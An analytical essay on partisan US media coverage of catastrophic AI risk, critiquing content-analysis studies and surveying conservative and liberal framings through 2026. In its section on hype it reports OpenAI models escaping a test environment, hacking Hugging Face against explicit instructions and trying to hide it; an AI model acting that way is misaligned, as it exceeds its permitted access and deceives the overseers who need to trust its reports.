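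The margins are wide because only about 458 of the 7,893 articles (5.8 percent) came from outlets rated right. For a share p in a random sample of n articles, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For misuse in right-rated outlets, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.431 × 0.569/458), or about 4.5 points. The left-rated group has about 967 articles and a margin of about 3.0 points. The margin on the difference between the two groups is √(4.54² + 3.03²), or about 5.5 points. The true gap on misuse could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points, even if sampling were the only source of error.

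Five websites published 430 of the roughly 458 right-rated articles, which adds to the uncertainty in the percentages for the right. Hot Air supplied 130, NewsBusters 116, the Daily Caller 108, RedState 50 and the Patriot Post 26. Statisticians allow for the resemblance between articles from the same outlet by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of articles per outlet and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 86, the average for these five sites, and a ρ of only 0.02, the variance is 2.7 times as large. The margin of error on the 43.1 percent then grows from 4.5 points to about 7.5, which is more than the gap between right and left. The gaps on discrimination and socioeconomic harm are larger and would probably remain after a correction of this size.

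NewsBusters is a particular concern because the site exists to criticize what it sees as liberal bias in the media. If 80 percent of its articles counted as misuse, the other right-rated outlets would average about 31 percent, below the average for left-rated outlets.

The finding that the right reports less about economic harm applies to conservative opinion sites but not to the business press. Outlets rated right-center covered socioeconomic and environmental harm more than any other group, in 40.2 percent of their articles. Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business published about 94 percent of the articles in that group.

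### Opposite complaints in the same category

In the study's examples, outlets on the left and right reported different kinds of discrimination, which largely reconciles the high figure for the right with the earlier finding that liberal outlets worried more about biased AI. Outlets rated right complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed "the founding fathers as people of color" and that ChatGPT might favour the left because it had learned from Wikipedia. They also reported that moderation software flagged negative comments about women as hateful more readily than the same comments about men. Outlets rated left wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of color, and about Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when a facial recognition match led police to wrongly arrest her for carjacking.

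The two sides also feared different kinds of misuse. Outlets on the right often feared that the government might "make AI woke" or use it to remove conservative opinion from the internet. Other articles on the right objected that chatbots recommended The Washington Post and NPR as reliable sources. Outlets on the left worried that AI would "elevate extremist content" and help conspiracy theorists spread baseless claims of voter fraud. Misinformation was the only category in which the two sides had similar fears as well as similar amounts of coverage. Both warned that AI-generated falsehoods could damage democracy.

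Outlets on the left and right can therefore report the same category of risk but have conflicting complaints about it. A rule requiring companies to filter hateful output, for example, would address one of the left's complaints and aggravate one of the right's. This conflict is much closer to what DiMaggio and colleagues mean by polarization than a difference in topics would be, and Allaham and colleagues reasonably see it as the beginning of politicization.

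The study's evidence about wording is weaker than its evidence about topics. The researchers had GPT-4o summarize harms instead of copying sentences, so some of the phrases they quote may be GPT-4o's and not the outlet's. They checked its summaries of 50 articles and were satisfied with 48. But a summary can be accurate and still make an article sound more or less partisan than it was.

### Where extinction is hidden in the American data

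The American comparison has no separate figure for extinction. The MIT list puts it in a category called "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which covers AI pursuing its own goals, AI with dangerous capabilities, unreliable AI (including chatbots that get sums wrong), AI whose reasoning nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems. The whole category accounted for 1,604 American articles, or about 20 percent.

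Other catastrophic risks are listed under different categories. A race that leads companies or countries to release unsafe systems counts as socioeconomic harm, and using AI to build weapons of mass destruction counts as misuse. Allaham and colleagues mention "a very few" articles on the left about AI advising terrorists on biological weapons.

Coverage of the system safety category varied significantly with outlets' political rating (p = 0.002). That test compares five groups of outlets on the whole category, so it doesn't show whether coverage of extinction in particular varied. For extinction, the study relies on quoted examples. In those examples, outlets rated left wrote about unreliable products, such as a ChatGPT with "crude guardrails that can be easily broken", while outlets rated right wrote about AI "annihilat[ing] humankind" or causing a loss of control over civilization.

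The researchers don't report how many articles on each side fit this description, so the examples could be typical or just the most vivid ones. The examples agree with the 27-country result but support it only modestly, because the two studies used the same search tool, period and ratings, and probably many of the same American articles.

Allaham and colleagues also observed that coverage in this category did not include politicized language, unlike coverage of discrimination and misuse. If that is right, conservative sites may have written about extinction more often by late 2024, but they had not yet used it to criticize liberals.

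### How often GPT-4o chose the wrong category

To test GPT-4o's labels in the 27-country study, two of the researchers labelled 1,060 summaries by hand and agreed with each other almost perfectly. GPT-4o's labels matched theirs on 64 percent of the summaries, and many of the others were plausible. The researchers judged 155 of GPT-4o's 1,060 labels, or 14.6 percent, plainly wrong.

Researchers usually summarize such errors with precision, the share of items a model puts in a category that actually belong in it, and recall, the share of items belonging in the category that the model finds. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). GPT-4o's macro F1, the unweighted average of its F1 scores across all categories, was only 0.60. Its F1 score for existential risk was much higher, at 0.84, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.95.

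Human coders labelled 38 of the summaries as existential risk. GPT-4o found about 36 of these and wrongly added about 12 others, for a total of 48. If it made errors at the same rate in the whole collection, the true share of articles on existential risk would be closer to 5.7 percent than 7.2 percent. GPT-4o also rarely left a summary out of the risk categories. The human coders judged that 97 of the summaries described no real harm, and GPT-4o identified only about five of those.

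The researchers report accuracy for all outlets together, and 38 examples are too few to divide by political rating, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o's errors affected both sides equally. If they did, the comparison between left and right would be roughly intact. But suppose existential risk appeared in 6 percent of articles on each side and GPT-4o found 95 percent of them. The published figures of 6.8 and 9.1 percent would still result if false positives added 1.1 percentage points on the left and 3.4 on the right. This could happen if conservative columnists wrote more often that censorship or "woke" software would destroy civilization, since the category includes the collapse of civilization.

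The six-country study reports a much higher macro F1 of 0.90, and a perfect score for system safety, on a sample of 300 summaries. Its categories are broader, which makes them easier to classify correctly. Because system safety covers both extinction and faulty chatbots, the perfect score doesn't show that GPT-4o could tell them apart.

The published instructions to GPT-4o also contain mistakes. In both papers, the definition printed for "existential threats" is about fairness and unequal access to AI, and seems to have been copied from the category above it. If the researchers used that text, GPT-4o must have relied mainly on the category's name, and its score of 0.84 suggests it usually applied the category as they intended. The six-country paper prints the other study's list of 32 labels instead of the MIT categories reportedly used, so outsiders can't repeat that test exactly.

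Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how much such errors affect research conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time. Classifying ideology and frames produced some of the highest error rates, above 65 percent for certain models and settings. A model's accuracy explained little of the risk, so the F1 of 0.90 is only limited evidence that conclusions drawn from the labels are correct.

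The risk was lower for large effects and approached 70 percent for results near the threshold of statistical significance. By that standard, the 11-point gap on discrimination is fairly reliable, but the 2.3-point gap on existential risk is not.

### Which outlets are missing

The researchers could download only 26 percent of the eligible articles in the 27-country study and 18 percent in the six-country study. Despite paywalls, the American sample has 503 articles from The Washington Post and 366 from The New York Times. But it has few from the country's two best-known conservative news organizations. The lists of the largest outlets in each political class imply at most 58 articles from The Wall Street Journal and at most 26 from Fox News. The results for the American right therefore describe a few opinion sites, and most conservatives get their news elsewhere.

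More than a third of the articles in the left-rated group came from Mashable, a website about technology and internet culture. The Atlantic's 172 articles would have made it the second-largest source in that group, but Media Bias/Fact Check evidently placed it in another class. AllSides rates The Atlantic Left, so a study using AllSides ratings would have had a noticeably different left-rated group.

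Both collections end in October 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office and almost two years before the public warnings of September 2026. They can serve as a baseline for later changes but do not describe current coverage.

### What later studies add

Later research fills some of these gaps, but apparently nobody has published a count of how often left and right outlets covered AI extinction risk after October 2024.

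*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) provides the missing data on the Wall Street Journal. Among 387,051 Journal articles from 2016 to 2025, the share containing both an AI term and a risk term rose from 0.31 percent to 7.70 percent, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022. Shen used software to group these articles into recurring topics, then matched the topics to the same MIT categories that Allaham and colleagues used. Some topics matched privacy, misinformation, misuse and socioeconomic harm, but none matched AI system safety.

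The Journal may still have covered loss of control. Topic software finds themes that recur in many articles, so it can miss a subject that comes up briefly in articles about something else. Topic labels can also be misleading. When Shen looked at the days on which "misinformation" coverage peaked, the articles were mainly about AI regulation, including the European Union's AI Act and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. The "misinformation" label therefore probably included some coverage of AI safety.

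Another problem is that some outlets cover news in general negatively, not just AI, as Piper and Pearman (2026) point out in *The Many Morals of AI*. They had two language models extract the moral of each AI story from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Cautionary morals were 15.1 points more common in North America than elsewhere, but the difference shrank to 5.0 points after adjusting for the more negative tone of North American news. Articles on other subjects were even more negative than those about AI.

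Allaham and colleagues found that outlets at both ends of the political scale reported more of nearly every kind of risk than outlets in the centre. This could reflect how those outlets cover news in general. An outlet that presents most news as alarming will probably present extinction that way too, even if it has no distinctive view of AI. Testing this would require a comparison set of articles on other subjects from the same outlets. Piper and Pearman had such a set, but Allaham and colleagues did not.

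Even an accurate count of the risks an outlet reports would not show what the outlet wants done about them. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed AI professionals. They identified the choice between slowing AI down and speeding it up as a central part of the public argument. Two outlets could mention extinction equally often and still take opposite sides on that choice, with one treating the danger as a reason to stop and the other dismissing it as an excuse for regulation.

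## How conservative outlets frame catastrophic AI risk

Conservative outlets disagree about whether to slow AI down. Some treat warnings of extinction as exaggerated or self-interested, and worry more about China, left-wing bias in AI models and heavy regulation. Others, mostly populist, describe AI as a threat to workers, families or humanity, and want the government to restrain the companies that build it.

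### What Fox News stresses

The counts by Allaham and colleagues included very little from Fox News, the country's largest conservative outlet. *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Sakina Hansen, 2026) studies Fox's coverage of AI risks since the release of ChatGPT. It finds three main ways that Fox represents AI risk, none of which is extinction: as a Chinese threat to the nation, as overreach by "the Left", and as something individuals are responsible for handling.

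Hansen used discourse analysis, which interprets how language presents a subject, including who seems threatening and which responses seem reasonable. This method can show how Fox's arguments about AI fit together, but it doesn't measure how often Fox mentions extinction. The network could mention extinction fairly often and still match Hansen's description, for instance by warning that a Chinese AI might cause it.

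Hansen calls the pattern a "red-techno scare", after the red scares, the periods in the twentieth century when American politicians and newspapers warned of communists infiltrating the country. Hansen argues that Fox's coverage is a new form of anti-communism and that it narrows the range of government responses to AI that seem legitimate. Presenting Beijing as the danger could make a rule that slows American companies look like surrender, while presenting the left as the danger could make a regulator look like a censor. Coverage that treats coping with AI as up to each person could also suggest that the government has little to do.

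A Fox segment from 18 May 2026 illustrates the emphasis on individual responsibility. The anchor, Harris Faulkner, described a Gallup poll in which the share of Gen Z excited about AI had fallen from 36 to 22 percent. Her guest, Ben Ferguson, responded that Gen Z should "get on board or get run over". The clip appears in *Fox guest tells college students worried about AI taking their jobs* (2026) by Media Matters, a liberal media monitoring group. The group picks out conservative broadcasts it objects to, so its clips are not a fair sample of Fox.

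Hansen also argues that Fox's coverage is part of an attempt to "reconstruct capitalism". This claim is harder to establish because it concerns the coverage's purpose as well as its content. Hansen's stated goal is to promote AI that improves society, and a researcher with other politics might group the same stories differently.

Some of the pattern may not be unique to Fox, since Democrats also warn about China. CaMP Anthropology's *American Paranoia* (2024) describes an informal exercise in which the researchers gave ChatGPT articles from Fox and The New York Times and asked what each author was afraid of. They discuss paranoia about AI as common to both outlets. The exercise is far too informal to contradict Hansen, but a study of one network can't show how that network differs from others.

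Hansen's study and the counts by Allaham and colleagues are systematic evidence about conservative coverage. Individual columns and broadcasts can show how conservative commentators defend a frame, but not how common that frame is.

### Left-wing bias as the real danger

In November 2025 David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI and cryptocurrency czar, said on the podcast of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the danger he saw in AI was closer to George Orwell's *1984* than to *The Terminator*. The Western Journal, a conservative site, quoted him as fearing "AI that lies to you" and that "rewrites history in real time" to suit the people in power. Sacks thought the usual term, "woke AI", trivialized the problem.

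Legal Insurrection, a conservative blog, called AI a threat to human autonomy and pointed to an existing product, Google's Gemini, which had produced pictures of black Vikings and female popes. The same article defended the Kansas Reflector, a nonprofit newsroom, after Facebook's software flagged the newsroom's article about climate change as a security threat and blocked sites that tried to share it. The blog's complaint is therefore partly about automated censorship in general.

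Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential* summarizes the Republican view that state laws against "algorithmic discrimination" force companies to build diversity rules into their models, which then give distorted answers. The Daily Wire's September 2026 essay *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* gives a reason to think the stakes are high, predicting that AI will replace search engines within a few years and that whoever runs the models can then decide what people are able to find out.

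Some conservatives warn of AI censorship but dismiss other fears about AI. Dan Schneider of the Media Research Center, the conservative group behind NewsBusters, appeared on *Fox & Friends* on 30 December 2025. He rejected predictions of mass layoffs but warned that AI systems had proved "excellent at censoring conservatives" (MRC Free Speech America, 2025). Similarly, Allaham and colleagues found that right-rated outlets reported attempts to "push a leftist agenda" as a misuse of AI.

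People who fear Orwellian AI and people who fear losing control of AI tend to want opposite remedies. If the danger is censorship, the best protection is many competing models, including open ones that no company or government can alter after release. But having many unsupervised models increases the risk that one will evade human control. The first group would see a federal agency with the power to approve models as the main threat, while the second would see it as a safeguard.

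### China as the greater danger

The argument that China is the greater danger starts from the belief that technological leadership made America powerful. In a Fox News opinion article, writers from both parties credited innovation with America's dominance in the twentieth century and argued that the country must win the AI race. On this view, as accelerationists also argue, a safety rule is dangerous if it causes America to lose its lead.

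Writers from both parties have used the race frame, so it isn't exclusively conservative. In the Fox coverage that Hansen describes, it appears alongside hostility to the left, and Fox combined the two in its 2026 coverage of data centres. Ilana Berger, writing for Media Matters, found people on Fox News and Fox Business attributing local protests against data centres to "far-left activists" who wanted America to lose the race. Some also accused the protesters of having links to China. Experts who spoke to *Wired* doubted that Beijing was directly involved.

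Fox has also aired the opposite conclusion. In September 2026 its anchor Bret Baier interviewed a former AI researcher who said an arms race would be disastrous and that countries had no choice but to cooperate.

### "Doomerism"

In November 2025 Suzanne Scott, the chief executive of Fox News Media, told students at the University of South Carolina that there was "too much doomerism in the storytelling of AI". She was discussing their careers rather than warnings of extinction. According to Mediaite's *Fox News Embraces AI to Build ‘Newsroom Tools’*, she also told them that AI was "not a job eliminator" and that learning to use it early would put them ahead of their bosses. The university's own account, *Suzanne Scott, CEO of FOX News Media, headlines 2025 Baldwin Lecture* (2025), quotes her as saying that AI tools "shouldn't be feared".

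Scott's company had a practical interest in the subject because it had spent about a year developing AI tools for its newsroom with the software company Palantir. Fox later put its own video about her "doomerism" remark at the top of other AI articles on its website, including the one about winning the race. None of this shows that Scott told journalists how to cover extinction risk.

The same video appears above a column that Howard Kurtz, Fox's media analyst, published on 16 February 2026 about a viral post by a man who works in AI. The man said that new models could do the technical part of his job without him, and Kurtz called the post the rare piece that had completely changed his view of an issue. Fox promoted the column as being about an "apocalyptic warning", but the harm it described was mostly unemployment. Kurtz repeated a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company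 Anthropic, that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

The column mentions catastrophe only briefly, when Kurtz quotes Anthropic as saying that it did not believe its model had "dangerous coherent goals". He then quotes Noah Rothman of National Review, who complained that the debate had almost no room for bad outcomes "that fall short of catastrophism". Kurtz ends by calling himself agnostic. Software that searches for words such as "apocalyptic" and "catastrophic" would probably misclassify the column as an article about extinction.

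Four months earlier, Kurtz (2025) had written about extinction itself in *Apocalypse Now*, a column that mocks the alarm but shares some of it. He described The New York Times and The Washington Post as having joined an "apocalyptic rhetoric race", quoted Yoshua Bengio's fear that an AI would design a pathogen to eliminate humanity, and joked that a one-in-four chance of extinction left a three-in-four chance of survival. But he also found it strange that AI's makers had not built in safety measures, and wrote, "We created this Frankenstein, and it's starting to act like a monster."

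Other writers who complain about doomerism make three main arguments: past forecasts of disaster were wrong, AI is progressing slowly, and reacting to fear does harm. *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason in June 2023, makes the first argument. It recalls that Bertrand Russell put the odds of human extinction by the end of the twentieth century at about three to one, and that the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted hundreds of millions of deaths from famine in the 1970s. In 2026, The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* applied this reasoning to individuals, noting that the climate campaigner Bill McKibben had signed the 2023 statement on extinction from AI.

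A poor forecasting record is a good reason to distrust confident dates and odds, but it is less useful for judging whether a particular technology is dangerous. The record of extinction forecasts will also look poor regardless, because nobody would survive to record a correct one.

City Journal, the magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute, argued that AI progress will be too slow for AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and may kill nearly everyone by 2030. The article cites the economist Robin Hanson's view that the computing power needed for different tasks follows a log-normal distribution. On this view, most tasks cluster around a middling amount of computing power on a logarithmic scale, and a few need far more. Each doubling of computing power moves AI the same distance along that scale, so once AI passes the middle, each doubling lets it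 do fewer new tasks than the last.

Even if Hanson is right about the average task, AI could become dangerous by mastering a few important ones, such as AI research. The slowdown hasn't happened either. By September 2026, The Daily Wire's sceptical writer was describing AI as "advancing and scaling at an enormous speed".

People who think AI is powerful can also worry about overreaction to its risks. City Journal's *Should We Pause AI* begins with a 2023 White House briefing at which reporters laughed when a Fox correspondent asked about the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die. The article's author, an optimist about AI, did not find the question funny and feared that such warnings might halt a technology of immense potential.

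### Extinction warnings as a bid for regulation

A Daily Wire essay presents the extinction warnings of September 2026 as an "op" for regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over their regulator and use the law to eliminate competitors. Jacob Coxon had just resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and warned that self-improving AI could destroy humanity. The writer argues that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while reportedly falling behind OpenAI, that describing its product as dangerous would make it seem powerful, and that new rules might outlaw competing open-source models.

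The writer bases the claim of coordination mainly on timing. Officers of several AI-policy nonprofits shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes, and these nonprofits had received money through a fund that advises a major investor in Anthropic. Current Anthropic employees also endorsed the post, and nearly all the politicians who responded by demanding regulation were Democrats.

This is weak evidence, because people who work on AI policy would probably share a post like Coxon's quickly whether or not they knew about it beforehand, and donors worried about AI tend to fund many of the same groups. Coxon said no when Baier asked whether he had coordinated his resignation with a third party. A warning can also be true even if someone profits from it.

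The writer accepts this last point and says the concerns should be taken seriously whatever the motives behind them. The writer also calls misalignment, in which AI systems develop goals that conflict with human interests, the "core risk" of AI, and criticizes both conservatives who "want to do nothing" and those on the left who want total control. Someone who read only the headline would misjudge the writer's position.

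Two of the essay's arguments against the risk of extinction are less careful. The writer says companies have no incentive to end humanity, since they would die too. This is true, but the usual argument is that companies might lose control of an AI by accident. The writer also says that nobody has quite explained how AI could kill everyone, although Kurtz had included Bengio's lethal pathogen scenario in a column a year earlier. Later, the writer finds it plausible that AI could help people make biological weapons.

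Similar suspicions exist in Britain. In *Broad-church Conservatism can't handle AI*, on the website ConservativeHome, Fletcher (2026) noted that Amodei had published a 20,000-word essay on AI's dangers just as Anthropic began raising US$30 billion, and wrote that "cynics may infer ulterior motives."

### Family, faith and human dignity

Other conservative writers object to AI because it might harm human relationships and people's sense of their own worth. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argues that AI must strengthen the family and that companies are not natural stewards of human flourishing. The Claremont Institute, another conservative think tank, publishes The American Mind, where *A Conservative Approach to AGI* argues that tools should continue to serve the "permanent things that make us human".

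News programmes usually convey this frame through the stories of individual families. On 30 November 2025, *Fox News Sunday* interviewed Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after allegedly becoming emotionally attached to a chatbot. The Fox News listing describes the interview as a mother's push for online safety. Such a story gives conservative viewers a reason to distrust AI companies that does not depend on believing a forecast about extinction.

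The concern for human dignity comes closest to catastrophic risk in *Conservatives Must Resist AI Accelerationism*, an article in the populist magazine Compact. The article attacks "successionists", who think AI should replace humanity. It quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who said in 2023 that people should not resist succession but "embrace it and prepare for it", and the former Google chief Larry Page, who called replacement "the next stage of evolution". The article counters with the conservative thinker Russell Kirk's warning about the "cult of Progress", which values new things merely because they are new.

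Compact complains that some influential people would welcome the destruction of humanity by AI, while safety researchers mostly fear that it will happen by mistake. A conservative who values inherited ways of life would reject a world of machines even if the machines were brilliant and happy, so better engineering wouldn't answer this objection. But few accelerationists openly endorse replacing humanity, and quotations from Sutton and Page don't show what most of the industry wants.

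Some of this language comes from safety campaigners who sought conservative support. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller gave a talk titled "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything" at the 2025 National Conservatism Conference in Washington. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference*, he says he went to build a coalition, because campaigners had neglected conservatives even though Republicans controlled the federal government. Extinction warnings in conservative settings may therefore reflect a campaigner's choice of audience as much as a change of mind among conservatives.

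Religious arguments do not unite the right either. The America First Policy Institute quotes Pope Leo XIV approvingly on keeping technology from "denying the essence of humanity". The Wall Street Journal's editorial board is much cooler about his 2026 encyclical on AI. In *Pope Leo's AI Manifesto* (2026), it welcomes his defence of human agency but complains that he "mostly recites the most pessimistic prophecies", and compares his call for regulation to the politics of Bernie Sanders.

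### The tech right and the populist right

The editorial argues from the free-market right that new technology has historically spread information and raised living standards, and that Western governments already regulate nearly every part of business. Jason Riley's *The Biggest AI Risk Is Foolish, Fear-Driven Policies*, in the Journal's opinion pages, makes a related case against heavy regulation and redistribution. It cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would profitably automate about 5 percent of tasks over a decade and add roughly 1 percent to the economy. That estimate concerns how quickly businesses will adopt AI and provides little evidence about whether a more capable system could escape control.

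The Journal as a whole is less uniform. Its news reporters broke the story of Coxon's resignation, and The Daily Wire's writer attacked their coverage as credulous. Peggy Noonan's opinion column of 14 February 2026 echoed the alarm in the viral post that had impressed Kurtz, according to a blogger's account in *Peak AI Panic is Back* (2026).

National Review also leans towards optimism, but some of its contributors expect serious trouble. On its podcast *The Editors*, one speaker compared early advanced AI to powerful industrial machines moving at random through a neighbourhood. He thought large accidents were quite likely but an apocalypse was not, and he recommended being "bullish" on the technology. In the article Kurtz quoted, Rothman objected to doomerism partly because he disliked the assumption that only a bigger state could deal with disruption from AI.

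Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, has used his programme *War Room* to argue for restraint on AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the show ran "episode after episode" attacking AI companies over copyright theft and the destruction of jobs. Bannon called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind" while attacking the administration's plans for AI infrastructure, according to AlterNet's *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns*. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reported that by September 2026 he and Sanders were both arguing that Washington was moving too slowly to rein in AI.

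Many of Bannon's complaints about AI concern work and the power of a few companies, though his rhetoric sounds like a warning of extinction. His reasons are also political. AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap* cites Axios reporting that some of Trump's most ardent supporters feared AI would ruin the working-class voters who had elected him. This fear doesn't require believing that AI will kill anyone, but it leads to the same demand as the extinction argument, which is to slow the companies down.

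Populists disagree about what should replace the companies' power. Bannon, like Sanders, has endorsed partial nationalization of AI companies, according to Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*. A magazine article from Blaze Media, which the broadcaster Glenn Beck helped build, has the same villains but proposes nearly the opposite remedy. It describes Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen as a common enemy of the populist right and the "woke Left", and supports hackers and small companies that want everyone to be able to run and modify AI on a laptop.

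Letting millions of people have their own copies of AI models would be a great improvement for someone who mainly fears a few billionaires or a federal censor. But it could be the worst arrangement for someone who fears losing control of AI, because nobody could recall a dangerous model once it had spread that widely.

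## How liberal and left-wing outlets frame catastrophic AI risk

Writers in liberal and left-wing outlets mostly agree that governments should restrain AI companies, but they disagree about whether AI could kill everyone. Some dismiss the warnings as advertising or a distraction from present harms, while others think the danger is real. Many blame corporate power for whatever goes wrong without taking a position on extinction.

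### The distraction argument

The distraction argument, which treats public attention as limited, became prominent in 2023. That June, days after researchers and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, Matteo Wong argued in The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* that such warnings diverted people from harm AI products had been causing for years. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt makes a similar complaint about journalists. As Nielsen summarizes her work, reporters who put extinction first effectively divert attention from discrimination, inequality and the environmental harm AI causes.

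Left-wing writers returned to the argument in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had turned an esoteric debate into a gut-level question for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people. In The Intercept, Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons, and that technology executives are getting very rich in the meantime.

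Branko Marcetic makes a milder version of the argument in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He accepts that people should worry about rogue AI, but he thinks the debate misses the point because flawed AI already does immense harm. In one of his examples, reported by CNN, an American military analyst used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely listed components for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes had taken off for an interception before officials realized the mistake.

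Marcetic adds that a war between the United States and China could easily go nuclear. A nuclear war would cause mass deaths, so he is himself describing a catastrophic AI risk, though one that comes from AI being unreliable rather than highly intelligent.

The evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms is weak. Extinction took up little of the coverage that Allaham and colleagues counted, and in an experiment, reading about it did not make people worry less about present harms.

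The argument can also suit people who want no regulation. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete*, observes that critics of AI and accelerationists can agree that hypothetical threats should not determine present policy. The critics want rules for existing products, while the accelerationists want companies left alone.

### Extinction warnings as advertising

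Another complaint is that the AI industry profits from the warnings. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The writer Cory Doctorow applies the idea to AI. According to ICWA's *Who serves whom?*, he argues that the industry's trillion-dollar valuations depend on investors believing AI will transform the economy, and that apocalyptic warnings help by making the products seem powerful enough to end the world.

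Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders warn of extinction, they imply that their own work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. He says the warning also gives them a reason to continue, since they can claim that if conscientious people don't build the technology, worse people will.

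Seymour also thinks the theory of rogue AI rests on a confusion about goals. He sees a language model as a fixed mathematical function with no inner life and no more goals than a thermostat. Researchers may talk about its "goals" because this helps them predict its outputs, but the word only describes a regularity in what the model does. In his account, theorists who warn of extinction treat that regularity as a real cause, which could produce further goals such as staying switched on.

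This part of his argument is weaker than the part about money. A chess program has no inner life either, but it protects its queen because that helps it win, and it will still beat someone who denies that it has goals. The danger depends on whether a system reliably takes steps towards an outcome, including steps nobody wanted. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* that the models acted against explicit instructions and tried to hide what they had done. The incident shows a system taking unwanted steps that served its task, though it doesn't show that an AI would kill anyone.

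Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a different technical argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. As Phillips describes it, they regard AI as elaborate autocomplete that regularly invents things. If AI were only that, fear of superintelligence would be absurd. By 2026, this view was hard to reconcile with what AI could do at work. Jacobin's own review of *Obsolete* opens with a software engineer whose colleagues keep asking why he doesn't give a problem to Claude, Anthropic's model, which solves in minutes problems that have stumped the team.

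Some writers think that working in AI makes people less reliable judges of it. Ball (2026) argued this in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, in the British weekly The New World, and added that most predictions by people in the industry have been wrong. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, in Prospect, Ball calls extinction a story that the industry itself has imposed.

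The hype frame also appears outside the left. It reached the business press in October 2026 with Serazio's Fortune commentary, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). The Daily Wire and the progressive site Truthdig give readers nearly opposite reasons to distrust the warnings. The Daily Wire's writer also saw self-interest in the September warnings but feared they would produce regulation, whereas Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) treats the threat of apocalypse as a way to misdirect regulation and opposition.

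### How safety advocates answer the charge of hype

Coxon tried to answer the charge in advance, writing in his resignation post, "This is not a marketing stunt." Leigh Phillips gave a longer answer in Jacobin on 17 September, the day after Seymour's article. He concedes that the suspicion is reasonable, because Silicon Valley also oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and earlier predictions of doom came to nothing. But he points out that there really is a wolf in the story of the boy who cried wolf, and that the false alarms make people slower to respond to it.

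Phillips also argues that many of the people who want stronger precautions are independent academics, regulators and whistleblowers. His examples include Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government agency. These examples are good evidence that concern about AI extends well beyond the people selling it, but weaker evidence about extinction, because Bailey was warning about risks to banks. Phillips seems aware of this, since he says one can doubt that extinction is especially plausible and still conclude that AI is much more dangerous than critics of AI hype admit.

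Many campaigners also make demands that would be odd in a sales pitch. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar responded to the hacking incidents by announcing a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced research until a new safety system exists. A company seeking investors would be unlikely to want this law. Some company heads ask for milder rules that their own firms could meet more easily than small competitors, so the charge of hype fits them better than it fits people who want everyone to stop.

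A sincere warning can still help sell a product, but critics who accept that the speakers are sincere can base the hype argument only on the warning's effects. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, believe what they say. Sam Altman was making such remarks before he had any AI product to sell. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that months before co-founding OpenAI he said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime.

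### Corporate power and missing regulation

Many left-wing writers describe AI danger as something that powerful companies do to everyone else. Sanders and Schneier (2024), in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, objected in Jacobin to the industry's habit of calling AI a frontier. In American history, they argued, the idea of a frontier has given people permission for land grabs, imperialism and exploitation, and it could do the same for AI companies. (Nathan Sanders is a data scientist, not the senator.)

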